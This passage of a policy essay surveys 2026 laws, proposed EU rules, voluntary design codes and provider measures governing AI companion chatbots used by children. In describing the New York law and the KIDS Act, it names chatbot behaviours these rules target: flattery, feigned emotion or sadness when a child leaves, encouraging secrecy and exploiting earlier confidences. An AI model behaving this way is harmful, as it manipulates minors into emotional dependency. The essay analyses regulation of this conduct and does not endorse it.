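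The 2026 laws go much further. The main one, named after Adam Raine, requires built-in mental health resources and safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents or risk liability. Stanciuc reports that the package also requires yearly risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots. The alerts could save lives, but teenagers could also learn to avoid typing the words that trigger them, a danger the UN Committee saw in monitoring tools generally.

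A separate law pauses AI chatbot toys for under-16s for four years. Unlike the other measures, it makes no exception for well-designed products. That is easier to justify for toys than for assistants, because a four-year-old can hardly be expected to understand that a talking bear has no feelings, but the law also covers 15-year-olds.

New York regulates what chatbots say to children. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the ban covers suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, flattery, and encouragement of secrecy. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, adds expressing personal opinions and using something a child confided earlier. The bill's sponsor had in mind chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user leaves. Steyer called the law the strongest of its kind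 in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out to Levy that several of its terms are broad or undefined. Many replies fall between good teaching, such as "you've nearly got it", and flattery, such as "you're brilliant" after a wrong answer.

These laws may face the same First Amendment challenges as the design codes. A ban on flattery depends on the content of a chatbot's messages, much as the California risk assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked depended on content. Companies would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that it was.

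### The KIDS Act and memory

Existing EU law offers little protection against emotional dependency. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the consumer group BEUC that drew on tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI, finds that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires "significant harm", which often excludes psychological harm.

Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would apply the same duties to companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small companies, monitor those risks afterwards. If Clipwheel put Pip in its app, it could not activate Pip automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

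Roeingh doubts that companies can tell where attachment becomes dependency. He also notes that the article does not explicitly cover training, although training can make a model agreeable enough to feel like a friend without anyone designing it as one. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute welcomes the common framework but asks for clearer duties and independent verification.

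The memory rule involves the hardest trade-off. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This would make Pip feel less like someone who knows the girl. The exception exists because if she mentioned suicide on Monday, Pip's replies on Tuesday should reflect that. To use the exception, Clipwheel would have to go through her chats and keep the most sensitive parts, so it would need a strict rule against using them for anything else.

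### A voluntary process for developers

The 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code*, published in March 2025, is roughly the AI counterpart to IEEE 2089, which covers online services. It is voluntary and covers any AI system that affects children, including recommender systems. A team works through a checklist at each stage, from defining the system's purpose, through data, development and deployment, to monitoring, complaints and retiring the system. The system must meet nine criteria, including that it suits children's development, is reliable and offers redress.

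The last stage matters more for companions than for most software. If Clipwheel suddenly shut Pip down, a girl who had talked to it every evening for a year might feel it as a loss. Like IEEE 2089, the code sets out a process, so following it can lead Clipwheel to plan for this but can't determine how much attachment is too much.

### What the main providers do for teenagers

By early 2026 the providers had taken different approaches. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and turn off memory, and may alert the parents if it detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026 it began using behaviour and account data to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18, and giving those users a more restricted version. Adults it mistakes for minors can verify their age. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025. Meta announced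 in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but kept its general assistant available to them.

Character.AI's rule gives children the most protection against dependency but also restricts their use the most. OpenAI's rule lets them keep using the chatbot as a tutor, but it relies on age inference, which can miss children, and on parents linking their accounts.

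### Would limits cut children off from useful help?

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that protection should start with parental controls, because bans and sweeping age or content restrictions ignore differences between families. ITIF prefers the approach of the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would let parents customise a child's chatbot, though it calls the bill flawed. The point about family differences is a serious objection to a minimum age. In 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent. A 15-year-old whose parents refused, or who could not safely ask them, would lose a source of advice as well as a simulated friend.

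This objection has less force against rules on particular features. According to Popular AI's *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (2026), the law requires operators either to remove the banned features or to establish that the user is an adult. Pip could therefore go on explaining equations to the girl, since a chatbot doesn't need to feign heartbreak to teach algebra. JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, also includes regulating design features rather than content among the principles in its *Supplementary Report* (2026). OpenAI supported the Adam Raine law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

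Some chatbot features support both tutoring and companionship. A tutor that keeps no record of a girl's trouble with fractions will teach her less well, so a ban on memory would hinder her learning even if she never treats the chatbot as a friend. Lawmakers could let a chatbot keep a record of her schoolwork but not of what she confides in it. Time limits raise a similar problem, because if a limit covers every use of a chatbot, an hour of revision counts the same as an hour with a simulated boyfriend.
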